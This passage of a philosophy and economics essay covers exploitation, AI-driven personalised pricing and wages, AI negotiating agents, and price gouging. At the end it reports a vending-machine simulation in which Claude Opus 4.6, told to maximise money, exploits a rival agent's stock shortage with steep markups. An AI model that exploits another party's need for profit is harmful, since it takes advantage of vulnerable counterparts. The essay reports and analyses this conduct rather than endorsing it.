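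Vrousalis (2016) replies that Arneson's approach misses some cases of exploitation and makes the concept add nothing to that of unfairness. He also has an answer to the sandwich example. In the clearest cases of vulnerability in his 2013 article, a person needs something that only one other party can supply, and that party may refuse. A lunch customer with several cafés nearby isn't in that position, but the owner is. Suppose, though, that the vendor knows the owner is stuck and renews at 1,100, which splits the gains over her old fallback equally. She still depends on the vendor, and it still makes 900 a month from her. It is hard to see what the vendor has done wrong by charging that fee, although its power over her may be objectionable in itself.

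Vrousalis still offers a useful check. He thinks that we treat someone with respect only if we could openly give her our reasons without cause for shame. It is easy to tell the owner, "We charge 1,100 because that shares the benefit," but hard to say, "We charge 4,000 because you've sacked your bookkeepers."

Ferguson keeps unfairness and adds awareness. His account went through several versions, each of which he rejected because it let off somebody who deserved blame:

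- **The exploiter must intend an unfair gain.** A company opens a shop in a poor region for strategic reasons and foresees that it will pay unfair wages there. Saving money on wages isn't its aim, but it is still to blame.
- **He must know that the gain is unfair.** A man believes that prices ending in an odd number are unfair on Tuesdays, and one Tuesday he charges $151 for an apple. The price really is unfair, but his silly reason for thinking so doesn't amount to knowledge.
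- **He must believe that the gain is unfair.** Someone convinced that exploitation is only about domination may think he is exploiting a worker on fair terms. If the terms are in fact unfair, he is an exploiter with a mistaken theory.

So Ferguson settled on the condition that the exploiter believes, or should have believed, that his unfair gains wrong the other party. This explains the bus case, because the company has no particular reason to think that its gain from Ferguson's ride wrongs him. He and the company can therefore trade unfairly all year without either exploiting the other. The theory also implies that a slaveholder who blamelessly failed to see that slavery was wrong would not count as an exploiter. Ferguson accepts this, but insists that such people must have been very rare and would still have wronged the people they enslaved.

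He has since gone further. In Ferguson (2025), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, he argues that an unfair division is neither the only nor the main wrong in exploitation, because valid consent overrides it. If that is right, and the owner's consent to the renewal is valid, then the lopsided split alone doesn't make the vendor's conduct wrong. The argument is strongest when a person could easily have gone elsewhere and chose to be generous or careless. It is weaker here, since all that the owner's signature clearly shows is that she prefers 1,000 to 500. (Whether a deal that benefits both sides can ever be worse than no deal is a separate dispute.)

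### When software sets the price

Now suppose software quotes the renewal fees. The vendor told it only to maximize revenue, and it has learned from past renewals that customers without their own bookkeepers accept large increases. Nobody at the company has looked at the owner's quote of 4,000.

For Vrousalis this changes little. He holds that exploitation needn't be intentional, and imagines a man buying a coat cheaply from someone he takes for an eccentric millionaire. The seller is in fact giving up his last possession to buy food, so the buyer exploits him without knowing it. In later work, Vrousalis argues that a kindly capitalist who gives all his profits to charity still dominates his workers, since competition disposes him to get as much labour out of them as he can. The vendor is similarly disposed to use its power over the owner, whether a manager or a program works out the figure.

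On Ferguson's account, we have to ask who was aware of what. The program may estimate that the owner has a 90% chance of accepting 4,000, but that prediction is not a belief that the fee wrongs her, and the company receives the money. So we should look for awareness among the people who run the company.

A manager who chose the revenue target knowing that it would hurt trapped customers most is like the company with the new shop. She foresees the unfair gain even if she only wanted higher revenue, and she presumably realizes that it wrongs them. If nobody foresaw it, the question is whether somebody should have. Ferguson thinks that people who try to keep themselves ignorant are usually culpable for their ignorance. Many complaints from long-standing customers would count against the vendor, as would a decision not to record how the program arrived at its quotes. The case is harder if a junior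 analyst noticed the pattern but had no way to report it. The company as a whole may not have known, but it is at fault for having no way to find out.

Individual pricing also makes it harder for a vendor to excuse not knowing how the gains are divided. The bus company charges everyone the same and doesn't know what a trip is worth to each passenger. A vendor whose software estimates the most each customer will pay has much of this information. If it also records which customers have lost their staff and which can't export their records, it can work out roughly how the gains are divided in each contract. It could then have the software flag any renewal that leaves the customer with less than, say, a third of the surplus.

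A company could do all this honestly and still fail to notice that its fee is unfair. On Ferguson's account it would not be an exploiter, but the fee would still be unfair, and the owner could reasonably ask for some of her money back without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Under an equal split, the vendor would owe her 1,650 for each month she paid 4,000 if her fallback is 500, or 2,900 if her fallback is 3,000.

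## How AI changes bargaining, prices and wages

To take most of the surplus from a customer, a vendor has to know how much she would lose by leaving. A sales manager with hundreds of accounts usually can't work this out for each one, so he charges everybody about the same, which protects customers who have nowhere else to go. AI weakens this protection because software can estimate each customer's loss at little expense. Economists call it first-degree price discrimination when a seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. Regulators and newspapers usually call data-driven attempts to do this personalised pricing or surveillance pricing.

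### One fee or two

Imagine that the vendor has four customers. Each earns 5,000 a month with the service and costs the vendor 200. Three of them still have their bookkeepers and would make 3,000 without the service, so they will pay up to 2,000. The fourth is the dependent firm, which would make 500 and will pay up to 4,500. (A customer who does equally well either way stays.)

| Vendor's pricing | Three customers who could leave | Dependent customer | Vendor's monthly profit |
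|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 for everyone | stay at 2,000 each | pays 2,000 | 7,200 |
| 4,500 for everyone | leave | pays 4,500 | 4,300 |
| Separate fees | stay at 2,000 each | pays 4,500 | 9,700 |

If the vendor must charge everyone the same, 2,000 is its best fee. Raising it to 4,500 would gain 2,500 in profit from the dependent firm but lose 1,800 from each of the other three. Once the vendor can tell the customers apart, it can charge the dependent firm 4,500 and the others 2,000. Its profit rises by 2,500, all of it from the dependent firm, and the service is no better than before.

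The vendor can profit from a higher quote without being sure that a customer is dependent. If it thinks the customer is dependent with probability *p*, a quote of 4,500 earns 4,300 × *p* on average, while a quote of 2,000 earns 1,800 for certain. The higher quote is better when *p* is above about 42%. If the vendor knows only that one customer in four is dependent, it should quote 2,000, but a modest clue about a particular customer is enough to raise its estimate from 25% to 42%. A vendor that keeps a firm's books has excellent clues, because it can see that the payroll no longer includes a bookkeeper, how much cash is in the bank, and whether anyone has ever exported the records. It might still leave some room for error, which would explain a renewal at 4,000 instead of 4,500.

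The single fee protects the dependent firm only while enough other customers can leave. If the vendor has forty customers, 2,000 is its most profitable single fee as long as no more than sixteen are dependent. If seventeen are dependent, the vendor earns more by charging 4,500 and losing the other twenty-three.

### The case for individual prices

Some buyers do better when the seller can tell them apart. The think tank American Action Forum's *What the FTC Should Want to Know About Surveillance Pricing* gives the standard economic argument that a seller with one price turns away people who would pay more than the product costs to supply but less than the price. Suppose the example had a fifth customer, a tiny firm that would gain only 800 a month from the service. It won't buy at 2,000, although serving it would cost just 200. The vendor won't cut everyone's fee to 800, because five customers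 at that fee would leave it only 3,000 a month after costs. If it can charge separate fees, it can offer the tiny firm 700, and both gain.

There is good evidence that personalised pricing can raise profits in practice. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, 2023) studies ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site whose customers are businesses looking for staff. The company quoted prices at random, and Dubé and Misra used the responses to predict what different customers would pay. They estimated that personalised prices would raise profit by 19% over the most profitable single price. Customers as a group would lose, but more than 60% of them would be better off. The most profitable single price was well above what the company had been charging, so personalised pricing looks a little better for customers in this comparison than it would against the old price.

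When customers depend on a vendor, the poorest may pay the most. Defenders of individual prices often assume that people who will pay more are richer, which may be roughly true of business-class seats. But in the example with separate fees, the firm that pays 4,500 is left with 500 a month, while each firm that pays 2,000 is left with 3,000. This happens because the vendor bases the fee on how bad the customer's alternative is. So the defence works well for the tiny firm and badly for the bookkeeper, though the same software could quote both their fees.

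### What pricing tools can do, and what firms do with them

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools to hand over information. In January 2025 it published staff summaries based on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the pricing software company PROS (FTC, 2025). Some tools can use a shopper's location, browsing and past purchases to estimate how sensitive she is to price and produce a personal price or discount. Others, made for businesses that sell to other businesses, can generate a quote in milliseconds during a negotiation.

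One of the staff's examples is very close to the bookkeeper's case. A pharmacy could send discount codes to occasional customers who seem to be drifting away, but not to regular customers, because they would probably buy anyway. The regular customers then pay more.

The FTC staff were describing what the tools could do, and had not yet established what they did to prices. The pharmacy example is hypothetical. The companies claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, but they had an interest in saying so, and some objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices. In its press release, the FTC went further and said that personal details "can be frequently used" to charge people different prices. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the agency was publishing hypothetical cases "rather than robust factual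 findings". (Andrew Ferguson now chairs the agency and is not the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson.) He was right about the evidence, but the staff's summaries are still useful as a list of what to look for.

The agency has since turned to companies that set prices themselves. On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine of them to explain how they use personal data: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes how companies use personal data to set prices*, the companies must describe their formulas and data, and document whether their methods raise or lower prices or widen access to products. They must reply within 45 days of receiving the orders, which don't accuse any of them of breaking the law.

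Several of the companies deny the practice in the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (2026). Delta said it has never used, tested or planned fares that target individuals based on personal data, and Walmart's chief executive said the company doesn't use income, shopping history or willingness to pay to set prices. Target said only that it doesn't use personal information to *raise* prices, which leaves room for personal discounts. Giving discounts only to customers who might leave has the same effect as adding a surcharge for those who won't.

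Since 10 November 2025, New York has required companies that set a consumer's price with an algorithm using her personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA," according to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted As Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*. The law survived a free speech challenge, and each violation can cost up to $1,000. It exempts insurers and regulated financial institutions, and according to Mondaq's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is In Effect*, its definition of personal data excludes location data that ride-hailing apps use.

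It also exempts offers to existing subscribers below their contract price. So a streaming service that charges 30 a month could use software to pick out subscribers who are likely to cancel and offer them 20, without displaying the notice. If it instead charged everyone 20 and then raised the price to 30 for subscribers it expected to stay, each subscriber would pay the same, but the service would have to display the notice.

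Even where the notice appears, a shopper doesn't learn whether she is paying more than other people, or why. The federal agency's proposed policy of August 2026 would require more. Mondaq's *(I Always Feel Like) Somebody's Watching Me* explains that businesses should disclose the basis for a personalised price and the types of data behind it, and that a vague phrase such as "specially selected" probably wouldn't be enough. Maryland went further in April 2026 and passed the first state ban. The bookkeeper would probably get no notice in New York, because the law protects consumers and she is buying for a business, and she would have no alternative even if she did get one.

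In January 2026 New York's attorney general wrote to Instacart about reports that its customers saw substantially different prices. Those differences alone don't show that Instacart used customers' data, since random price tests would also produce them. Instacart says that retailers set the prices on its site and that it doesn't use personal information to set them.

### Paying each worker the least she will accept

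An employer or platform can use AI to estimate the least each worker will accept, and offer that. Suppose a ride-hailing company needs four drivers for four trips, and each passenger pays 20. Three drivers won't accept less than 12, but the fourth, whose rent is due on Friday, will accept 8. If the company pays everyone the same, it has to pay 12. If it can identify the fourth driver, it can offer her 8 and keep another 4. Her record of accepting low-paid trips might be enough to identify her, so accepting one low offer makes another more likely.

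In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the law professor Veena Dubal (2023) discusses companies that pay workers different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using formulas the workers can't see. The strongest evidence on what has happened to ride-hail drivers comes from Britain. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing, under which fares and pay vary with conditions. Drivers' pay fell and became less predictable, while Uber's share of the fares rose. Drivers also spent more time waiting, and inequality between them grew.

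These findings are grounds for a serious complaint about how the gains are divided, but they don't show that Uber offered particular drivers less because it predicted they would accept less. Gaps between drivers could also widen if the new system favoured certain hours or places. The researchers worked with drivers and trade union organisers, so their sample may differ from Uber drivers in general. Comparing two periods also picks up other changes between them, such as in the number of drivers on the road.

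The US inquiry could help settle the question. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, it covers drivers' phone usage, their history of accepting offers, and which jobs companies show to or hide from each worker. A platform can lower a driver's pay by showing the better trips to others, even if it never quotes her less than anyone else for the same trip. The companies must also explain how they divide customers' payments with workers. Instacart has already said that it pays its shoppers according to distance, number of items and expected shopping time.

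### When AI agents do the bargaining

If the vendor uses AI to set its fee, the owner could use an AI agent to bargain for a lower one. This might not restore the balance if the side with the stronger model gets the better deal.

In an experiment reported in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), more capable AI models generally negotiated better prices. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba haggled over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, with five different budgets for the buyer. OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, while the much older GPT-3.5 did worst overall. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, larger ones got better deals in both roles. However, o3's hard bargaining also meant that it closed fewer deals than average.

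The seller's choice of model affected the discount much more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across selling models when the buyer used GPT-3.5, but by only 2.6 points across buying models when the seller used GPT-3.5. If that holds more widely, upgrading an agent helps a vendor more than a customer.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 of the company's employees told Claude, its AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the employees' real belongings without human approval. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The run whose deals were carried out produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

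For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable, since the average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Yet participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the middle). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. The participants were colleagues trading things they could do without, and Anthropic sells the stronger model, so the price differences may not carry over to ordinary markets. But people elsewhere would plausibly also fail to notice when a weaker agent gets them a worse deal, since hardly anyone sees the deal a better agent would have made.

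In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer who knew how strong demand was and a seller who didn't had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 negotiated with the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 took more whether it was the buyer or the seller.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the surplus |
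|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |

Upgrading the buyer's agent gained the buyer about ten percentage points against the weaker seller and less than three against the stronger one. Three percentage points of the bookkeeper's monthly surplus of 4,300 would be about 130.

When models from different companies negotiated, the stronger model didn't reliably get the better deal. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google, whereas Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9% as a seller. These results differ from Zhu and colleagues' because the two experiments compared different things. GPT-3.5 and o3 are years apart, while Liang and Xu's cross-company matches were between flagships that all handled the task well. A large gap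 in ability probably decides who gets more, but among models of similar ability, how each company trained its model may matter as much. The weakest group of models also accepted a contract that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

The experiments also seem to disagree about whether instructions matter, most likely because an order to be tough changes an agent's tone, while a number changes which offers it should accept. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once it accounted for the prices people had asked for. In Liang and Xu's experiment, telling both agents how much each side would lose by waiting mattered more than the choice of model. A deal one round later was worth 90% as much to a patient agent and only 40% as much to the least patient. In the OpenAI pairings, buyers took about 67%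 of the surplus when they were the patient side and about 26% when the seller was. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that agents with larger budgets settled for smaller discounts, although they were told to get the lowest price. The bookkeeper would therefore be unwise to tell her agent that she could pay 4,500 if she had to, because it might settle for a higher price.

None of these experiments tested what happens when one side has a much worse fallback. Liang and Xu gave both sides nothing if they failed to agree. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) did vary the fallbacks and the time pressure on each side, but most of the models ignored both. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. Those were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and newer ones may be better at using a stronger position.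 But the newer models in Liang and Xu's experiment still split the gains more evenly than theory predicts. When the seller was patient and the buyer impatient, the buyer got about 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%.

Liang and Xu point out that a firm can instruct its agent to be more patient than the firm is. The owner could try this, but in their experiment both agents took the stated patience as fact, whereas her vendor keeps her books and can check how many months she could last without the service. A better agent also wouldn't change the 500 a month she makes if the talks fail.

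## Judging high prices charged to desperate people

The bookkeeper and her vendor have dealt with each other for three years. Sellers can also charge very high prices to people they have never met and whose troubles they did nothing to cause.

In September 1996 Hurricane Fran cut off electricity to more than a million people around Raleigh, North Carolina. Food was rotting in the heat, and people with diabetes had no way to keep their insulin cold. Four young men from Goldsboro, a town an hour away that the storm had largely spared, rented two freezer trucks, bought a thousand bags of ice at $1.70 each, and drove to Raleigh. They asked more than $8 a bag. Residents were angry but paid. The Cato Institute's *The Problem with Price Gouging Laws* reports that police arrested the men.

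Most people in Goldsboro did nothing for Raleigh that week, and nobody arrested them or called them greedy. Yet the four men did more for Raleigh than their neighbours. Everyone who bought a bag preferred the ice to the $8. If the men had stayed at home, those buyers would have kept their money and lost their food or medicine. It is puzzling that we blame people who gave some help more than we blame people who gave none.

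What the men did is usually called price gouging. In *Price Gouging*, the economist Michael Giberson quotes a definition by the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, who applies the term when the prices of necessities rise after an emergency to levels that appear unfair or exploitative. Zwolinski thinks this appearance is usually misleading.

### The nonworseness claim, step by step

Zwolinski's main moral argument is the nonworseness claim, which the vendor used in defence of its renewal fee. Spelled out for the ice, it goes like this:

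1. The men had a right not to sell ice in Raleigh at all.
2. Each sale at $8 left both the buyer and the men better off than no sale.
3. Both sides agreed to it.
4. It harmed nobody else.
5. If one act leaves some people better off than another act would, leaves nobody worse off, and has the agreement of everyone involved, it can't be morally worse than the other act.
6. So selling at $8 was no worse than staying at home, and since staying at home wasn't wrong, neither was selling at $8.

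Steps 1 to 4 are factual claims about the case, and for many sales at least one of them is false. In early 2020 Matt Colvin, a Tennessee man, bought about 17,000 bottles of hand sanitizer to resell online at a large markup. He had sold only 300 when Amazon and eBay began to restrict such sales. The Goldsboro men brought ice to a town that was short of it, but Colvin bought bottles that other shoppers would have found on the shelves at the normal price. His sales may have been good for his customers, but his buying harmed those other shoppers, so step 4 is false in his case.

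Step 1 can be challenged too. One can accept that selling at $8 is no worse than staying at home and conclude that staying at home is worse than we thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the claim only ranks the two acts, which leaves open whether to think better of the price gouger or worse of the person who did nothing. A Goldsboro resident who stayed at home with a freezer full of ice, watching the news from Raleigh, may have deserved more blame than anyone suggested. But few of us think that everyone within an hour's drive of a disaster is obliged to bring supplies.

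If steps 1 to 4 hold, anyone who still thinks the $8 price was wrong has to reject step 5. Philosophers have mostly worked on finding a good reason to reject it.

### Zwolinski and Snyder on who gets the ice

Zwolinski also argues that high prices do good. *Is price gouging good* (2019), a philosophy teacher's blog post, describes two of the ways. A high price gives outsiders a reason to buy cheap ice elsewhere and drive it in, and it leads people who could manage without ice to leave it for others. High prices also give local sellers a reason to stay open despite the danger.

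According to Giberson, the philosopher Jeremy Snyder grants that markets generally allocate goods efficiently even after a disaster, and that any critic of gouging has to confront the good that price increases do. In *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?* (2009), Snyder argues that gouging is wrong because it undercuts fair access to essential goods. University at Buffalo's *Reading Guide #25*, a set of questions for students of the paper, mentions his example of a New Year's Eve party at a ski resort, which he uses to show that a steep price rise isn't wrong in itself. Nobody needs to attend the party, whereas a high price for insulin shuts out people who need it and can't pay.

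Suppose Raleigh has 100 bags of ice. Three hundred households want a bag at the usual price of $2, but only 100 want one at $8. Twenty of the 300 need ice to keep insulin cold, and 12 of those can afford $8.

| How the shop sells its 100 bags | Insulin households that get ice |
|---|---|
| $8, to whoever pays | 12 of 20 |
| $2, first come, first served | about 7 of 20 |
| $2, insulin households first | 20 of 20 |

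At the high price, eight households that badly need ice go without, which is Snyder's complaint. But with only a price limit, about thirteen go without, because people who want cold drinks are as likely to reach the front of the queue as anyone else. If only five of the twenty households could afford $8, more of them would get ice through the queue than at the high price. So the result depends on how many of the people in greatest need are also poor, and on whether the shop can find out who needs the ice.

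Snyder wants merchants to limit both price increases and the amount each customer can buy. A purchase limit helps if people would otherwise stock up. Zwolinski replied that a limit might change who gets the ice, but he saw no reason to think the new distribution would be fairer, and a limit wouldn't bring more ice to town. If the $8 price brought in another truck and the price then fell to $5, perhaps 16 of the 20 households could pay. Snyder (2009) responds in *Efficiency, Equity, and Price Gouging* that efficiency matters as a means of getting people enough of what they need, not as the goal itself.

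Snyder's complaint applies better to a Raleigh shopkeeper who raises the price of ice already in her freezer than to the men from Goldsboro. If she had kept the old price, some poorer customers would have had a chance at that ice. The men brought ice that wouldn't otherwise have been in Raleigh, so their price excluded people only from ice they had added to the supply.

Some economists now think that the concept of price gouging makes sense within economic theory. *Price gouging* (2025) defines it as occurring in a competitive market when lowering the price below the level that balances supply and demand would increase social welfare. This can happen only if we value a dollar more in some people's hands than in others', since otherwise, by a standard theorem, the competitive price can't be improved on in this way. A later version of the note gives sandbags during a flood as a possible example,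 because the purchase strains poor buyers while sellers collect a windfall.

The economist Scott Duke Kominers gave a further reason for holding prices down during the pandemic. Low-paid workers staffed the buses, grocery stores and hospitals, so even a selfish rich person would want them to have disinfectant. If high prices keep them from buying it, other people catch the disease, so step 4 of the nonworseness claim fails again.

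### Evidence on price limits and supply

It is hard to measure how much supply a price limit keeps away, because nobody records deliveries that were never made, but the Raleigh case allows a rough calculation. North Carolina's law forbade "unreasonably excessive" prices during a declared disaster, which in practice has usually meant a rise of no more than 5%. Ice had sold for $1.75 a bag in the area before the storm, according to the Cato Institute, so the limit would have been about $1.84, or 14 cents more than the men paid. A thousand bags would have brought in about $140 to cover two rented freezer trucks, the fuel and four people's time. At that price they would almost certainly not have made the trip.

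This supports Zwolinski's point that high prices attract new sellers. But new sellers don't always add to the supply. Someone who finds boxes of masks sitting unused in a warehouse does, but Colvin didn't, because he bought up bottles that shoppers would have found anyway. We can't tell from the price alone whether a seller has added supply.

Critics of gouging answer that supplies can arrive without high prices, because governments and charities can bring in ice and give it to those who need it most or distribute it by lottery. Defenders of high prices reply that officials are overstretched after a disaster and know little about who needs what, while anyone with a truck can tell from an $8 price where ice is short.

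A pandemic is a harder test for the argument that high prices draw in supply. *Crisis Prices*, an article on market controls during the pandemic, distinguishes local emergencies from lasting global crises. It reports that American prices for N95 masks rose by 6,000% during April 2020. After a hurricane, nearby towns usually have ice to spare. When masks run short everywhere at once, moving them around helps much less, and high prices do good mainly by encouraging factories to make more. That takes time, so for the first few weeks higher prices may mainly determine who gets the existing masks.

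Neither argument for high prices works well in the bookkeeper's case. Charging her more doesn't free up the software for someone who needs it more, since the vendor can serve another customer at a cost of 200 a month. The vendor also doesn't need to charge her 4,000 to keep supplying her, because it makes a profit at any price above 200. It could say that it built the service because it hoped to earn such fees. This argument is better, but it supports a high price for everybody at least as well as a high price for those who can't leave.

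### Helping on unfair terms

One could reject step 5 by saying that a person may be free not to help, but must help fairly if she does. We accept duties like this in other parts of life. A shop owner, for example, doesn't have to hire anyone, but if she does, she may not pay one worker less than another because of his race, even if he would rather have the badly paid job than none. A defender of the nonworseness claim can reply that discrimination harms other people by spreading contempt for a whole group, so it fails step 4. That is true, but the worker himself also seems to have a complaint.

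The philosopher Robert Goodin's account suggests what a desperate buyer's complaint might be. He holds that exploiting someone means playing for advantage when it is inappropriate to do so, and that we have a duty to protect vulnerable people whatever made them vulnerable. On this view, a seller who sees a woman with warming insulin should think about how to help her. He goes wrong by treating her need as a reason to charge more, which the person who stayed in Goldsboro has not done.

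Zwolinski has argued that laws against gouging show at least as much disrespect as gouging does, because they override the choices of buyers and sellers. This may be a good objection to the laws, but it doesn't show that the seller behaved well. Goodin's view has a different problem. The buyer would much rather meet a seller with bad motives than no seller at all, and if the seller wrongs her, it is odd that she would choose to be wronged.

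Benjamin Ferguson has turned this conflict into a paradox. He lists four claims, each of which seems plausible:

- A deal that benefits both sides, and to which both agree, is better than no deal.
- Unfair deals are wrong.
- A permissible act is always better than a wrong one.
- People don't have to make a deal merely because both sides would gain from it.

Suppose $8 for a bag of ice is unfair, so selling at that price is wrong. By the first claim, staying at home is worse. By the third claim, anything worse than a wrong act is also wrong, so staying at home was wrong and the four men were morally required to sell their ice. The same reasoning applies to any trade. In Ferguson's example, it implies that Bob does wrong by not buying an apple from Alice, which nobody believes.

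Ferguson solves the paradox by weakening the first claim. He says that when deals that benefit both sides are possible, at least one of them is better than no deal, but not necessarily all of them. If $4 would have been a fair price for the ice, selling at $4 was better than staying at home, but selling at $8 could still be worse. A deal can be worse than no deal only when the seller could have offered fairer terms. Ferguson argues that some price in the range acceptable to both sides must be fair, so the men always have a decent way to help. If nobody could have covered the cost and risk of the trip for less than $8, that price was not unfair.

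The solution is consistent, but it has an uncomfortable implication. If the men will sell only at $8, staying at home ranks above going, and a friend who cared only about their doing right would seem to have to tell them not to go, even though the people in Raleigh would want them to come.

In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), Joe Horton finds the same difficulty in rescues that don't involve money. He imagines a building about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both, and either way the building will crush your arms. You are allowed to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. But it would be wrong to save only one child, since you could save the other without further injury. It seems to follow that you should save neither rather than one, which is absurd.

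Horton argues that what you ought to do depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you ought to save both, and the sacrifice no longer excuses doing nothing. Only someone unwilling to make it may stand by. Likewise, in the ice case, anyone willing to make the trip for a fair profit ought to go and charge a fair price. We needn't tell him to stay at home, because that isn't what he ought to do either.

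The comparison is imperfect because the rescuer gives up nothing extra by saving the second child, whereas the seller loses $4 a bag by charging $4 instead of $8. A critic can answer that if $4 already pays him properly for the trip, he gives up only the unfair part of his gain, and wanting to keep it doesn't excuse the higher price. This seems right, but it depends on $4 being a fair price, which the comparison can't establish. The comparison is therefore of little use against someone who thinks $8 was fair.

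### Locke's corn and anchor

John Locke distinguished the cases without calculating a fair share of the gains. He imagined one ship carrying corn to Dunkirk, where there is almost a famine, and another carrying corn to Ostend, where conditions are normal. In his view, the merchant may charge much more at Dunkirk, as long as people there can afford it. If he charged less, speculators would buy the corn and resell it at the higher price, leaving the hungry no better off. Merchants also need profits in good markets to make up for losses in bad ones, and forbidding this would "quickly put an end to merchandising".

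In Locke's view, a seller who asks a captain in distress for fifty times the usual price of an anchor acts unjustly. Anchors are no scarcer than before, and the seller charges what this captain's danger allows him to get, whereas the corn merchant charges what the whole town is paying, which reflects how little corn there is. In the blog post *Exploitation at the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Zwolinski calls Locke's view subtle and "fairly compelling", even though some of the prices it treats as unjust would be acceptable under the nonworseness claim.

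On Locke's test, the $8 ice is closer to the corn, because ice really was scarce in Raleigh and the men weren't singling anyone out. The bookkeeper's renewal is closer to the anchor. Bookkeeping software didn't become scarcer in three years, and a new customer who could walk away might pay 600 for the service. The vendor also can't argue that it is recovering losses from her early years, because it earned 300 a month from her then.

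The test is less clear when a seller has only one buyer, because there is no general price to compare, or when every seller sets a separate price for each buyer, as AI increasingly allows. If sellers in Raleigh use software to charge each household the most it can bear, there is no longer a town price of the kind Locke approved, although the shortage is the same.

Ordinary people seem to be stricter than Locke. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler surveyed people in Canada by telephone. They asked about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm, and 82% of 107 people called this unfair. But 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to pass on a 30-cent increase in the wholesale price of lettuce to his customers.

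So most people think a seller may pass on higher costs but not profit from higher demand, whereas Locke's merchant may do both. The survey measures what people believe, not whether they are right. Respondents weren't told whether a price of $20 might bring more shovels to the town or leave some for those who needed them most. Still, these beliefs give sellers a practical reason to be careful, and they help explain why so many places have laws against gouging. According to the Richmond Fed's *Jargon Alert*, these laws often don't specify how large an increase is too much.

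### Rescue at a price

Courts have judged cases much like the captain's. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), two ships were in danger of colliding, and a tug's master offered help on the terms "£1,000 or no rope". The master of one ship agreed. An English court later refused to hold him to the price and awarded the tug £200.

The nonworseness claim implies that the tug's master did nothing wrong, because he could have steamed away, both sides gained from the rescue, and both agreed to it. The court still thought the price extortionate, but it granted him a reward rather than treating the rescue as something he owed for free. Courts that handle salvage (the rescue of ships and cargo) usually make such rewards generous so that other ships will come to help.

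This solution is attractive because it gives the rescuer a reason to come without letting him name any price he likes. Modern law keeps it. Under the International Convention on Salvage (1989), a court can change or annul a contract made under the influence of danger if its terms are unfair, and can also alter a payment that is far too large or far too small for the service.

Reviewing prices afterwards works well at sea partly because a court can assess the ship's value, the danger and the skill involved in a single rescue. A court could not do that for a thousand bags of ice sold to strangers. Zwolinski's arguments for allowing high prices are also weak in rescues at sea. He accepts that a market is inappropriate when someone is drowning and only one boat is near, because no rival can bring the price down. The tug was already there with a rope, so a lower price wouldn't have kept it away.

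The bookkeeper is in a similar position, with one supplier within reach and no time to find another. But in English law, a salvage court's power to change the price doesn't extend to ordinary business contracts, so her vendor would probably get its 4,000. Whether outsiders should be able to change the price in such contracts is a separate question from whether the price is wrong.

### The vending machine that ran out

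AI models have started to face this choice as sellers, at least in tests. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI models run businesses, has a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena in which models compete, each managing its own vending machine at the same location, according to Futurism. In a test reported in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their instructions were to do whatever it takes to have as much money as possible after a simulated year.

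According to Inc., GPT-5.2, trading under the name Owen Johnson, ran out of stock and asked Opus 4.6 to sell it some. The site Claude World quotes Opus 4.6's reasoning, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!", and reports markups of 22% to 75%.

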